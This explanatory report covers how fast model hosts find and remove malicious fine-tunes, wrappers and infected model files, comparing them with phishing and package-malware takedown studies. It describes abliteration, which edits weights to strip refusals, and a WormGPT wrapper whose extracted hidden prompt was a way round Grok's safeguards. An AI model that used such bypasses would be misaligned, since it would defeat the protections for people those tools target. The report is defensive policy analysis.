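# How fast model hosting platforms can find and remove malicious fine-tunes and wrappers

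## Model hosts, fine-tunes, wrappers and the steps of a takedown

A model host is a platform that stores artificial intelligence models for other people to download or run. The largest is Hugging Face. Civitai specialises in models that generate images, and Ollama offers language models that a home computer can run with a single command. Anyone with an account can upload a model, and a small share of uploads are malicious, such as files containing malware or image generators for producing fake nudes of a particular woman. Other people sell harmful services that run on an AI company's servers, without uploading a model themselves.

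Hosts and AI companies remove malicious fine-tunes and wrappers when they find them or when somebody complains. Researchers have timed the removal of malware and phishing pages (fake login pages that collect passwords) for two decades, but few have timed the removal of models. The older figures are the best guide available, though a model differs from a web page in ways that change what a fast removal achieves.

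### What a host stores

Each model on Hugging Face has its own repository, which Hugging Face describes as a version-controlled folder, meaning it keeps a history of changes to its files. Most of the repository's size comes from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that it learns in training and that determine its behaviour. The file format matters for security because opening a file in pickle, Python's older format for saving objects, can run whatever code its maker put there. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises uploaders to choose safetensors, a format for storing plain numbers, over pickle.

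Small configuration files stored alongside the weights specify how the user's software loads the model and formats a conversation before the model reads it. Attackers can use these files too. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which a configuration file pointed the loading software to a program that steals credentials. If the user had allowed the repository's own code to run, the theft began before the software had read any weights.

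The model card is the repository's front page. It gives the model's purpose, its licence and the model it derives from, but the uploader writes it, so a dishonest one can leave out awkward details. Some models also have a Space, a demo that visitors use in their browser without downloading anything, and these demos can do harm directly. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*, a summer 2026 audit of image-editing Spaces, found that 73% of the monitored requests were sexual and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person.

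Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, according to a malware scan by Düzgün (2026), *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The year before, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reported 1.86 million. The difference is very roughly 3,000 additional repositories a day, far too many for a moderator to review individually. In an earlier snapshot, *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that only 57,414 of about 2.56 million models, or 2.24%, had a link to a Space. To use nearly any of the others, a person has to download the files or find someone else who runs them.

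One model can also have a dozen repositories, because Hugging Face asks uploaders to give every variant its own. These variants include "quantized" versions, which store each number less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. A host that removes one repository has therefore not necessarily removed the model.

### Modified models and resold access

A fine-tune is a model made by editing an existing model or training it further. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned one called Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition. Its maker started from Mistral-Small-24B, a general language model from the French company Mistral, and reportedly reduced refusals to 2.2% of requests. This example comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the research firm 10a Labs.

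A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) gets a similar effect with a much smaller file. One of a model's weight tables, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The maker leaves W unchanged and trains two thin tables: B, with 4,096 rows and perhaps 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then runs on W + BA. The thin tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the original. The uploader shares only those, and the user supplies the base model. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a LoRA for making deepfakes can take as few as 20 images and 15 minutes to train on a consumer computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, so deleting the file may set its maker back only that long.

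An abliterated model is one whose weights someone has edited so that it rarely refuses a request. The method goes back to a 2024 paper in which Andrew Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a small part of a model's internal activity, a "direction" in its activations that an editor can suppress. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Audnai, an uploader on Hugging Face, offers an abliterated version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and claims that it refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests. Abliterating a model used to take some knowledge of how these models work inside. In late 2025 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann published Heretic, a tool that does it with one command, and Garcia and colleagues found that the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

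A wrapper is an app, bot or website that adds a prompt and an interface to a model that someone else runs. For example, a seller on a hacking forum advertised a Telegram bot as a variant of "WormGPT", a well-known name in that market. The bot wrote phishing emails and password-stealing code on request. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks got it to reveal the start of its hidden instructions and found Grok, xAI's commercial model, named in them. The product was a set of instructions for getting round Grok's safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. xAI is therefore the upstream provider, the company whose model the wrapper calls. A second WormGPT variant used Mixtral, whose weights are public. A seller can run Mixtral on a private machine, and then there is no upstream account to close.

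An API reseller sells access to other companies' models through an API, the channel by which one program sends requests to another. Some do so openly, such as OpenRouter, which discloses where it sends its customers' requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied undisclosed resellers, which they call shadow APIs, and found that individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services they identified. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single reselling network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with a new account replacing each one Anthropic banned.

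### Who gets hurt, and who wants the item gone

Out of these parts come three kinds of malicious item, and they hurt different people.

An infected model file harms the person who runs it. In November 2026, an account called Mir2k uploaded two language models with a Windows trojan added after the weights, in a part of the file that model-loading software does not read. An altered configuration setting made the model begin every answer with a line of code. If a user pasted that line into the Windows command window, it unpacked and started the trojan.

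A model built for harm does what its downloader wants and harms someone else. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found tools for making fake nudes of that official and of sitting members of Congress. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosts and counted 23,947 image models that their makers advertise for uses that hosts prohibit or restrict. This figure counts versions and copies separately. It also pools the rules of seven hosts, so a model may break one host's policy and satisfy another's. About three quarters of the models are for sexual images, which need not show any real person. The category for copying real people's likenesses has 935 entries.

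A harmful wrapper or resold service can hurt third parties, the upstream provider, or both. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that used exposed customer credentials to break into AI accounts, then resold the access with instructions for making intimate images of celebrities. The victims included the account holders, Microsoft and the people in the images. Buyers can be harmed too. Zhang and colleagues tested three shadow APIs sold as Google's Gemini-2.5-flash on medical exam questions and found accuracy of about 37%, compared with almost 84% for the model accessed directly through Google.

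Whether downloaders want a file removed matters a great deal for a takedown. People who learn that they have downloaded an infected file will delete it and may well warn the host. But someone who has downloaded a model for undressing classmates in photos wants it to stay up, and has every reason to save a spare copy in case it is removed. The classmates would want it removed, but they may not know it exists.

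Whoever uploads an infected file has to hide what it does from the people who use it, but once an analyst has found the trojan, there is little to argue about. The maker of a model built for harm has to advertise it so that customers can find it, and Wang and colleagues located theirs with search words such as "nudify". With these models, people can still disagree about whether a model was built for harm after it has been found. Stripping out refusals does not by itself settle this, since the maker may have no harmful use in mind. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models whose purpose is to break into systems or write malicious code, and in early October 2026 the company removed a GLM-5.3 version whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that its maker, Audnai, still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site in November.

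The categories can also overlap. Mir2k's infected files were themselves uncensored models, presumably because those draw downloads.

### The clock

A takedown happens when a host or another intermediary removes or disables an item. The process has six events. The hours below are from an invented example in which 10 people download an infected model every hour.

| Event | Hours since upload | What happens |
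|---|---|---|
| Upload | 0 | An account publishes the model |
| Detection | 60 | A security researcher finds the malware |
| Report | 70 | Her report reaches the host |
| Decision | 88 | A moderator agrees that the file is malicious |
| Removal | 90 | The host disables the repository |
| Disappearance of the last copy | 400 | Another host deletes the last public mirror |

The detection delay runs from upload until anyone able to act knows the item is malicious, which in this case is 60 hours. The response time runs from when the host receives the report until removal, which is 20 hours. Neither figure includes the 10 hours the researcher spent writing up her findings.

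An item's lifetime runs from when it is first known to be online until it is removed. If an item is uploaded at hour 0 and removed at hour 90, its measured lifetime is 90 hours when the upload time is on record, but only 80 when the earliest trace is a web crawl from hour 10. Phishing researchers often face this problem because fake login pages have no reliable creation date. Model repositories keep a dated history, but someone has to read it before the host removes the repository.

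By hour 90, people have downloaded the model 900 times. If the host had halved its response time to 10 hours, there would have been 800 downloads, and if it had removed the file as soon as the report arrived, there would still have been 700. Most of the exposure comes from the 60 hours in which nobody knew about the problem. A host can truthfully report a response time of under a day even when the file was up for almost four days.

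Real cases are harder to time. If the host's own scanner finds the file, there is no outside report and so no response time to measure. The starting point can also be disputed. Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November but added the trojan's trigger only on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), so the timeline could start on either day. The end point can be unclear too. That week's scan found five infected repositories, and Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) notes that a copy of one was still live on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled all five.

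### A page and a downloaded file

A phishing page works only while a server keeps sending it to visitors. Once the hosting company switches it off, the page can't collect any more passwords, though those already taken remain stolen. Wrappers on a commercial model and Spaces also depend on a live server. If xAI closes the account behind a Telegram bot, the bot stops working for all its customers at once, at least until the seller opens another account.

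Someone who has downloaded a model can keep running it offline after the host deletes the repository, because the weights are ordinary files and the software that runs them does not check whether the repository still exists. Deletion stops new downloads from that address, but the host cannot delete the copies people already have, and any of those people can upload the model elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 image models of real people to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them.

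People copy uncensored models even when no takedown has prompted them to, and deleting an original does not remove the copies. Garcia and colleagues found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed repackagings, about 2.4 for each original, many of them on accounts other than the original uploader's. The ratio is approximate because an AI classifier sorted the repositories and no human checked a sample.

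Leftover copies of an infected file mainly endanger their owners, who would gladly delete them if they knew. A public warning that names the files can therefore prompt owners to delete their copies, which removal from the host can't do. The warning has to be public because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the total of 2,428 for the five repositories in the November scan can't be used to identify whom to notify. For a model built for harm, a warning is useless at best and may advertise the model, but removal can still prevent further downloads from the host. In the invented case, removal at hour 10 would have left 100 downloaded copies in private hands and removal at hour 90 left 900, and the host can't reduce either number afterward.

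## How long phishing sites stay up, and why

The best record of how quickly hosts act in practice concerns phishing sites, with measurements going back to 2007. The researchers who took those measurements also found a fairly convincing reason why some pages disappear within hours while others stay up for months. That reason has little to do with web servers, so it may well apply to models too.

### Timing a removal

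Researchers usually measure how long a phishing page stays up from the time somebody reports it. In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) used reports from PhishTank, a public website where people submit suspicious links and volunteers check them. Their program recorded when an address was first reported to PhishTank, then fetched the page twice an hour. It also checked whether the contents had changed, because a generic advertising page often replaces the fake bank, and a program that only tested whether something loaded would count that as a live phishing site. The program counted a page as removed when the server returned a "page not found" error. If the server didn't respond, the program kept trying for at least 48 hours.

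This method measures when a page went down to within about 30 minutes. When the page went up is much less certain, because the figures leave out the delay before detection, which may be hours or days. Many pages were already gone by the time PhishTank's volunteers came to confirm them. Moore and Clayton could not tell these removed pages from mistyped addresses, so they excluded them, which makes hosts look slower than they were. Pages that nobody reported are also missing from the feeds, and because they probably last longest, their absence makes hosts look faster.

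A phishing page's disappearance does not prove that its host acted, because phishers abandon some pages and make others visible only to visitors from certain places. Bunton (2026), in a presentation for the NetBeacon Institute, which tracks domain name abuse, lists this among the problems of measuring removals. An "access forbidden" error may mean that the host suspended the account, or only that the page blocks visitors from the checker's country. NetBeacon's checks also become less frequent over time, dropping to one every 12 hours, so newer figures are not always more precise.

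### A short median and a long tail

Between February and April 2007, Moore and Clayton followed 1,695 ordinary phishing sites that were still up at the first visit. The mean lifetime was 61.69 hours and the median was 19.52 hours. About 57% of the sites were gone within a day of the report, but 28% lasted more than two days, and one stayed up for over seventeen weeks.

About half of the reports in that period concerned a single gang, known as rock-phish, which had made its sites harder to remove. An ordinary phisher puts a page on one hijacked server, and the page disappears when the server's owner deletes it. The rock-phish gang bought domain names and pointed them at a pool of hijacked machines, which passed visitors on to a hidden central server. When an owner cleaned up one machine, the gang pointed the name at another. To stop this, somebody had to persuade the registrar, the company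 that sells domain names, to suspend the name. The names were meaningless strings such as lof80.info, so a registrar could not see at a glance that anyone was impersonating a bank. The gang's 421 domains lasted 94.68 hours on average, with a median of 55.14. The gang then began trying fast-flux, in which a name points to five machines at a time and soon switches to another five. The 57 fast-flux domains in the study lasted 196 hours on average.

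In every group the mean is well above the median. Moore and Clayton found that the lifetimes of ordinary sites fit a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve. With time in hours, the centre of that curve, μ, is 3.011 and its standard deviation, σ, is 1.467. Both averages follow from these two numbers:

median = e^μ = e^3.011 ≈ 20.3 hours

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = e^(3.011 + 1.076) ≈ 59.6 hours

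Half of the logarithms lie below μ, so the median lifetime is e^μ. The mean is higher because converting logarithms back into hours spreads out the long lifetimes far more than the short ones. With these parameters, about 7.5% of sites last longer than a week, and they account for roughly half of the total hours phishing sites spend online.

Those hours matter because victims keep arriving. Some of the hijacked servers published their own visitor statistics, which gave Moore and Clayton usable daily figures for twenty phishing sites. On the day a site was reported, an average of 21 people reached the page that thanked them for their details, and 15 did so the next day. Only 200 of the 414 responses that phishers had left in readable files looked genuine, and the rest were junk or abuse, so Moore and Clayton halved the count. That gives about 18 victims for a site removed within a day of the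 report and 8 more for each further day.

Twenty sites is a small sample for the estimate of "8 per day", especially as the authors used it to calculate an annual loss of $160 million. The average number of responses varied between 5 and 25 from day to day, and one site, which they excluded because of missing data, drew more than 500 in one day. The estimate is good enough to show that a late removal still prevents some harm, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

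Moore and Clayton attribute the lognormal shape of removal times to the several separate things that have to go right before a site disappears. Someone must detect it, the internet provider may or may not have dealt with phishing before, and the bank may or may not have contacts with the police in that country. A toy calculation shows how this can produce a long tail. Suppose that a removal typically takes 20 hours and that four independent circumstances each either halve or double the time, with equal odds. A site is gone in 1.25 hours if all four go well and lasts 320 hours if all four go badly. The median is 20 hours, but the mean is 49, and the longest-lived 31% of sites account for 82% of the total time online.

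This explanation works only if the effects of the circumstances multiply. If each circumstance only added or subtracted a few hours, lifetimes would cluster around the average and month-old phishing sites would be very rare. Multiplication is plausible because an inexperienced provider is likely to be slow at every step.

Still, a good fit does not prove this account. A mixture of sites that somebody is trying to get removed and sites that everyone is ignoring could give a similar curve. The following year, Moore and Clayton found two such groups.

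### Who asks for the removal

The 2007 data already showed signs of this. Fake Capital One, NatWest and Flagstar Bank pages lasted around 12 hours on average, while fake Citibank and Egg pages lasted more than four days. None of these banks controls the servers its impersonators use. Either some banks were better at getting pages removed or the other banks' impersonators had picked hosts that were slower to remove them, and the data don't show which.

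*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) describes a cleaner test, which used phishing sites that imitated the two very well-known brands of a single e-commerce company. Moore and Clayton collected these sites in January 2008 using several feeds of addresses. One feed came from the company itself, so they could tell which sites the company had heard about.

Phishers had put 395 of the sites on free web hosting. The company knew of 240, and these lasted 4.3 hours on average. It had missed the other 155, which lasted 114.7 hours. The missed sites were 39% of the total but made up about 95% of the time online. On compromised machines, meaning servers that phishers had broken into, the 105 known sites lasted 3.5 hours and the 88 missed ones about 104. (A table in the paper prints 155 for the missed sites here as well, but only 88 brings the total to the 193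 sites that the authors found.)

Most hosts probably act within hours once somebody tells them about a site, and the missed sites probably stayed up longer because nobody did. The study can't rule out that the missed sites were unusual in some other way. But the company has far more time to notice a site that stays up for a week than one that vanishes in an hour, so if anything we would expect the known sites to have lasted longer.

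Moore and Clayton then compared phishing sites with other kinds of illegal or fraudulent site, including fake escrow agents and mule-recruitment sites. A fake escrow agent pretends to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. A mule-recruitment site advertises jobs for people who will pass on stolen money, perhaps without realising it.

| Type of site | Sites | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median (hours) | Who sought removal |
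|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free hosting, known to the brand | 240 | 4.3 | 0 | The impersonated company |
| Phishing on fast-flux networks | 314 | 96.1 | 25.5 | Banks and their contractors |
| Fake escrow agents | 696 | 222.2 | 24.5 | Volunteers |
| Mule recruitment | 67 | 308.2 | 188 | Mostly volunteers, as a low priority |
| Child sexual abuse images | 2,585 | 719 | 288 | Hotlines, mainly through national police |
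| Pharmacies on fast-flux networks | 82 | 1,370.7 | 1,404.5 | Apparently nobody |

A median of 0 means most of the sites were already gone before the first check. The 2007 study excluded such sites, so its averages are not directly comparable.

The authors conclude that how long a site stays up depends more on the motivation of whoever requests its removal than on the law or the technology. Their best evidence on technology comes from fast-flux networks, which criminals rented out for various purposes. An illegal pharmacy on such a network lasted about 14 times as long as a phishing site using the same technique. Banks were working to get the phishing sites removed, but the authors found no sign that anyone was trying to remove the pharmacies.

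Child sexual abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, yet sites hosting them stayed up for a month on average. Britain's hotline, the Internet Watch Foundation, expected British hosts to remove such images within 48 hours. For sites abroad, it passed its reports to the police or a partner hotline in the country concerned and took no further action. It told Moore and Clayton that contacting foreign hosts directly would be "treading on other people's toes". Police forces had tight budgets, could not act outside their own countries, and cared more about catching offenders than about removing web pages. Banks, by contrast, wrote directly to the hosts of phishing sites in any country. They usually got the sites removed, even though no law specified what their notices should contain or what would happen to a host that ignored one.

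In October 2007, mule recruiters impersonated the Draper Investment Company, a real firm, on seven domains. All seven sites disappeared around noon on 9 October, after an average of 40 hours. Eight days later the same design reappeared under the name of Cronos Investment. There was no such firm to complain, and those sites lasted 214 hours on average. The comparison is close to a natural experiment, but using a real firm's name did not guarantee a quick removal. Sites in the name of Lux Capital, also a real company, averaged 721 hours. Most impersonated firms only posted a warning on their own website.

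The evidence for the general conclusion is uneven. The mule figures rest on 67 sites, and the kind of hosting the child abuse sites used was unknown. The most careful part of the paper, the comparison of known and missed phishing sites, shows the effect of knowledge more than motivation, since the company presumably wanted all of the fakes gone. In practice the two go together, because a company that loses money to phishing pays people to look for it, whereas nobody was paying to look for fake escrow agents.

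Companies may also act only against sites that clearly harm their own customers. Mule recruiters helped criminals empty accounts at many banks, but no bank could be sure that removing a recruiter's site would protect its own customers rather than a competitor's, so the banks left removal to volunteers.

### Lists that nobody shared, and hosts that learned

Banks had a strong incentive to find phishing sites that imitated them, but they missed many, partly for commercial reasons. They hired specialist takedown firms, each of which kept its own list of phishing sites. If firm A found a fake page of a bank that had hired firm B, firm A had no reason to pass on the address. Firm B did nothing because it did not know the page existed.

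Moore and Clayton obtained six months of lists, including those of two such firms, and measured how much longer phishing sites stayed up when the responsible firm didn't know about them. They summarised the results in *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a 2008 post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security researchers' blog. Sites lasted about five days longer if the responsible firm never learned of them, and the delay averaged two days if it learned of them late. In Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, Moore says that the firm holding the contract did not know about more than a third of the pages impersonating its banks. According to the magazine, these pages accounted for more than half of the total time that phishing sites spent online. Moore and Clayton also estimated that $326 million a year was at risk, but this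 figure comes from their earlier victim model and so depends on the same twenty sites.

They proposed that the firms share everything, as antivirus companies had done with suspicious code since the early 1990s. Eric Olson of Cyveillance, a company in the business, objected in the comments on Light Blue Touchpaper that finding phishing sites quickly takes a lot of investment. If the best firms had to give their findings to weaker competitors, he argued, they would leave the market and banks would end up with worse protection. His worry about the firms' incentives is reasonable, but it does not change the finding that sites stayed up for days while somebody in the industry already knew about them.

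The host also affected how long phishing sites stayed up, though to a lesser extent. In 2007, phishing sites on Yahoo's free web space had a mean lifetime of 23.79 hours, compared with 53.11 hours on the Russian host by.ru. Yahoo was faster than this figure suggests, because about half of its phishing sites were gone before PhishTank listed them. All five free hosts in the comparison removed phishing sites faster than the average for ordinary phishing sites. Moore and Clayton attribute this to the customer relationship, because a host can delete a free page at the first sign of trouble but has to be careful about cutting off a paying customer. The same reasoning should favour quick removal on model hosts, where uploading is free.

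Hosts also improved with practice. Phishers began using the Italian free host alice.it in April 2007, and for about a month it removed none of their sites. In early May it started removing them, and it acted much faster from then on. Registrars of Hong Kong and Chinese domain names were similarly slow in their first month of dealing with the rock-phish gang. Moore and Clayton call this learning process becoming "clued up". Attackers therefore have a reason to keep moving to companies that have not yet seen their methods.

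### The record since then

In the largest recent study of phishing page lifetimes, *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) visited 286,237 phishing addresses every 30 minutes. The addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that pools reports. After detection, the pages stayed up for a mean of 54.04 hours and a median of 5.46 hours.

Since 2007, the median lifetime has fallen by almost three quarters but the mean by only an eighth, so the mean has gone from about three times the median to about ten times. The comparison is rough because the feeds differ and the 2025 study counts addresses, while the older one merged duplicates into sites. If the comparison holds, easy removals have become much faster and difficult ones have hardly changed. The gap is even wider for fake US Postal Service pages, which stay up for a median of 1.76 hours and a mean of 44.

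Google Safe Browsing, the list that Chrome, Safari and Firefox use to warn people about dangerous pages, flagged only 18.4% of the addresses. Flagging took 4.5 days on average, and about 84% of the flagged pages were already offline when they were flagged.

Lee and colleagues also found that pages whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, against 1.93 hours for pages that changed once. They infer that changing the design helps a page escape detection. It may, but much of the difference must come from grouping pages by their number of changes. A crawler that visits every half hour needs at least two days to see 100 changes, so a page that disappears after two hours could never be in that group.

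*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) followed 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months and found that they stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after a blocklist had listed them. A host may have deleted the page long before the domain was deregistered. For domains that phishers had registered themselves, the median time from registration to blocklisting was 16.3 days. Phishers can leave a new domain unused, so some of that time may have passed before the site could steal passwords, but the figures suggest that finding a phishing site takes at least as long as removing it.

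*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) studied what attracts phishers to a registrar, starting from about 28,000 domains that phishers had registered. How quickly a registrar suspended domains seemed to make little difference, probably because even a short-lived page can collect enough passwords to cover its cost. By contrast, each dollar off the registration fee was associated with 49% more malicious domains, and registrars that let customers' software register domains or open accounts had 401% more. The study counts only domains that somebody suspended within a month, though, so it leaves out the ones that stayed up longest.

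Government figures give some support to the idea that removal speed depends on who asks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) started seeking removals itself in 2016. Graham Cluley's *One year later, the UK's Active Cyber Defence is seeing good results* reports that in 2017 the median time online for phishing sites hosted in Britain fell from 26 hours to 3, and the share of sites posing as British government bodies that were down within 24 hours rose from 39% to 65.8%. There was no control group, so other changes may have helped, but Moore and Clayton would have predicted such a large drop soon after a determined requester appeared. The NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 5th Year* puts the median for government-themed phishing at 14 hours in 2021, five hours less than the year before.

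Even a persistent requester gets some sites removed much faster than others. The NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year* gives a median of one hour for cryptocurrency investment scams. For a group of five other types, including fake shops, phishing pages and servers that spread malware, the combined median is 56.29 hours. The NCSC made the requests in all of these cases, so the type of abuse or the kind of host must also affect how quickly a site comes down.

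Companies that sell takedowns publish much shorter times. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* claims a median of 33 minutes, compared with an unsourced "industry average" of 24 hours. Netcraft also works for the NCSC, and Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) reports 1.2 million takedowns in the past year, with more than half of the phishing addresses gone within an hour. Axur (2025), another vendor, gives a median of 9.76 hours over 44,000 removals. These are sales figures, but they may still be accurate. A vendor can time only the sites it knows about, so its figures leave out the sites it missed. The known sites correspond to the group that lasted about four hours in the 2008 study.

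Registrars respond more slowly and less consistently. The registrar NiceNIC (2026) reports that it received 28,176 complaints in April 2026, took 2.0 days on average to respond, and suspended 79% of the domains concerned. The DNS Research Federation (DNSRF), which tracks reported domains across the industry, found that registrars and registries (the organisations that run endings such as .com) dealt with fewer than 80% of reports within 24 hours. In a June 2026 letter to ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, Rose and Aaron (2026) describe efforts to stop criminals from buying domains in bulk as "partial and far from effective". Five registrars accounted for half of all blocklisted domains, and at one registrar 88% of new registrations were blocklisted.

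### What to expect for models

This evidence is about websites, and applying it to models is an inference. A moderator can recognise a fake bank login page in seconds, but judging a model may mean running it, so even a valid complaint could take longer to resolve. In both cases, though, the host has far more uploads than it can inspect and relies on other people to report the bad ones, and those people vary widely in how hard they look and how long they persist.

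Removal should therefore be fast when the item hurts somebody who knows about it and has the means to keep asking. A company whose name appears on an infected model is much like a bank whose login page has been faked. Security firms also have a reason to look for infected files, because finding one brings them publicity. An AI company whose model runs behind a criminal's chatbot has its own reputation to protect and can close the account without asking anyone. A politician who learns of a tool for making fake nudes of her has staff who can write to the host every day until the host removes it.

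Most women whose faces people have used to train such a tool have no staff and have never heard of the repository. Their case is closer to the 155 phishing sites that the brand owner missed, and those models will probably stay up until a journalist or researcher finds them. An abliterated language model may last longer. It has no particular victim, its downloaders are happy with it, and only somebody with a general concern about misuse would complain, so its case is closer to that of the online pharmacies. Hosts will probably be slowest in the first months after they encounter a new kind of abuse. When one host removes a model, a copy elsewhere may well survive because nobody tells the other host, much as takedown firms left phishing sites that targeted each other's clients online.

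## Malware in software packages and model files

Package registries and app stores keep every file on servers they control, so their staff can delete an item in seconds without asking anyone. Examples include PyPI, which distributes free Python code, npm, which does the same for JavaScript, Google's Android store and the Chrome Web Store. Hugging Face's staff can also delete items this way, so these platforms are the closest precedent for a model host. Removing a phishing page is harder, because someone has to work out whose server it is on and persuade the operator to act. Yet half of reported phishing pages disappear within hours, while malware has often lasted for months on registries and app stores. Most of the difference seems to come from how long it takes anybody to notice.

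### Packages, apps and browser extensions

A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers install by name. Many packages install others automatically, so one malicious upload can reach projects whose authors have never heard of it. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) studied 174 malicious packages that attackers published between November 2015 and November 2019. They compared the date of each package's public advisory with its upload time, which they took from Libraries.io, a service that logs new releases. The mean gap was 209 days and the median was 67. The longest was 1,216 days, for an abandoned npm package that an attacker had taken over.

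These are detection delays, since Ohm and colleagues did not time the deletions separately. One of their cases suggests that removal can be quick once malware is found. In December 2018 an attacker uploaded "jeilyfish" to PyPI, one letter away from the genuine package jellyfish. It fetched a script that stole the keys programmers use to log in to other computers. Almost a year later another package appeared that installed jeilyfish. In December 2019 somebody reported both packages, and PyPI deleted them the same day.

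The averages may be too high. Ohm and colleagues identified 469 malicious packages but could recover the code of only 174, mostly from mirrors and archives, because the registries had already deleted the originals. A package that was removed within an hour is less likely to have been copied. The data also end in 2019, and security firms now watch new uploads much more closely, so delays today are probably shorter.

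For Android apps there is a much larger study with a cleverer method. Outsiders can't see Google's removal log, so Shen, Vervier and Stringhini (2021), in *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps*, used phones as sensors. They had records from 11.7 million devices running Norton's security app between January 2019 and February 2020. When that app detected a harmful one, it logged the time and the store the harmful app came from. The lifetime of an app in a store is then

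lifetime = latest first detection on any phone − earliest first detection on any phone

If three phones install the same app from Google Play and Norton first detects it on 1 March on one, 20 March on another and 15 May on the third, the app's lifetime is 75 days, counted from the first date to the last. The average lifetime on Google Play was 77.64 days. On five other stores, the average ranged from 28.29 days (Oppo) to 65.76 days (Bazaar).

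The true lifetimes must be longer, because an app can be in the store before the first detection and after the last. The method also counts each version of an app's file separately. Shen and colleagues found 1,349 apps on Google Play that moved from one family of harmful code to another through updates, and these lasted 250 days on average.

The 77-day average starts when Norton's software already recognises the app, so Norton was warning its own customers about apps that Google still offered. Perhaps nobody told Google, just as takedown firms didn't share their phishing lists. Google may also have disagreed that the apps were harmful, since the study counts any app flagged by at least four antivirus engines, including aggressive adware. But disagreement about adware can't explain much, because malware lasted slightly longer on Google Play (78.72 days) than unwanted software (77.11 days).

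It is less clear that Google was slower than its competitors. Shen and colleagues suggest that Google may give developers a grace period to remove the offending code. Google Play also has far more users, so a Norton customer is more likely to install an app shortly before its removal, which lengthens the app's measured lifetime.

Browser extensions that break store rules may stay up even longer. Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, found that the Chrome Web Store took months or even years to remove them. Of the removed extensions, 86% were extremely similar to ones the store had already vetted, so comparing new submissions with old ones should have caught many of them. Antivirus engines would have helped little, since they recognised only 1% of the extensions that the store itself had flagged as malware.

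### Blocking first and reviewing afterwards

A registry can save some time after a report arrives by blocking installs before it reviews the code. Since 2024, PyPI's administrators have been able to quarantine a project after a credible report. Nobody can install a quarantined project and its owner can't change it, but the files remain, so an administrator can review the code without rushing and then delete or restore the project.

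In the invented case of a model downloaded 10 times an hour, the report arrived at hour 70 and the host removed the file at hour 90, after 900 downloads. If a moderator had glanced at the report and quarantined the model at hour 71, downloads would have stopped at 710, even though the review would have taken just as long.

Some quarantines will be mistakes. Blocking a harmless package breaks the software of everyone whose computer tries to install it that day, and a malicious competitor could file false reports to cause this. But an administrator can undo a quarantine, so the evidence for it can be weaker than the evidence for a deletion. Quarantine suits infected files well because an analyst can usually determine within a day whether a file is malicious. It can't reduce the downloads that happen before anyone notices the malware.

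### How a model can run code

Weights are only numbers, and numbers can't steal a password. Malware needs some other part of the repository to start it.

Pickle files are the oldest way to deliver malware through a model. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in the computer's memory, and those instructions can include function calls. Normally they call the function that rebuilds a table of weights, but a malicious file can call the function that runs system commands as the file loads, before the user has asked the model anything. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) documents this in a repository named cgruzicka/test-lora-weights. When the supposed LoRA files loaded, they ran commands to identify the machine and its user, collected the environment variables (where programs often keep passwords) and connected to outside servers.

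PyTorch, a library that many developers use to load models, has blocked such instructions by default since version 2.6, according to ThreatRoundup. People who run older versions or switch off the protection are still exposed.

Some models come with their own Python code, which has a legitimate use because the standard software may not support a new design yet. The user has to allow this code with a setting called trust_remote_code, and loading the model then runs a stranger's code. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes a fake version of Alibaba's Qwen2 that contained no neural network, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner.

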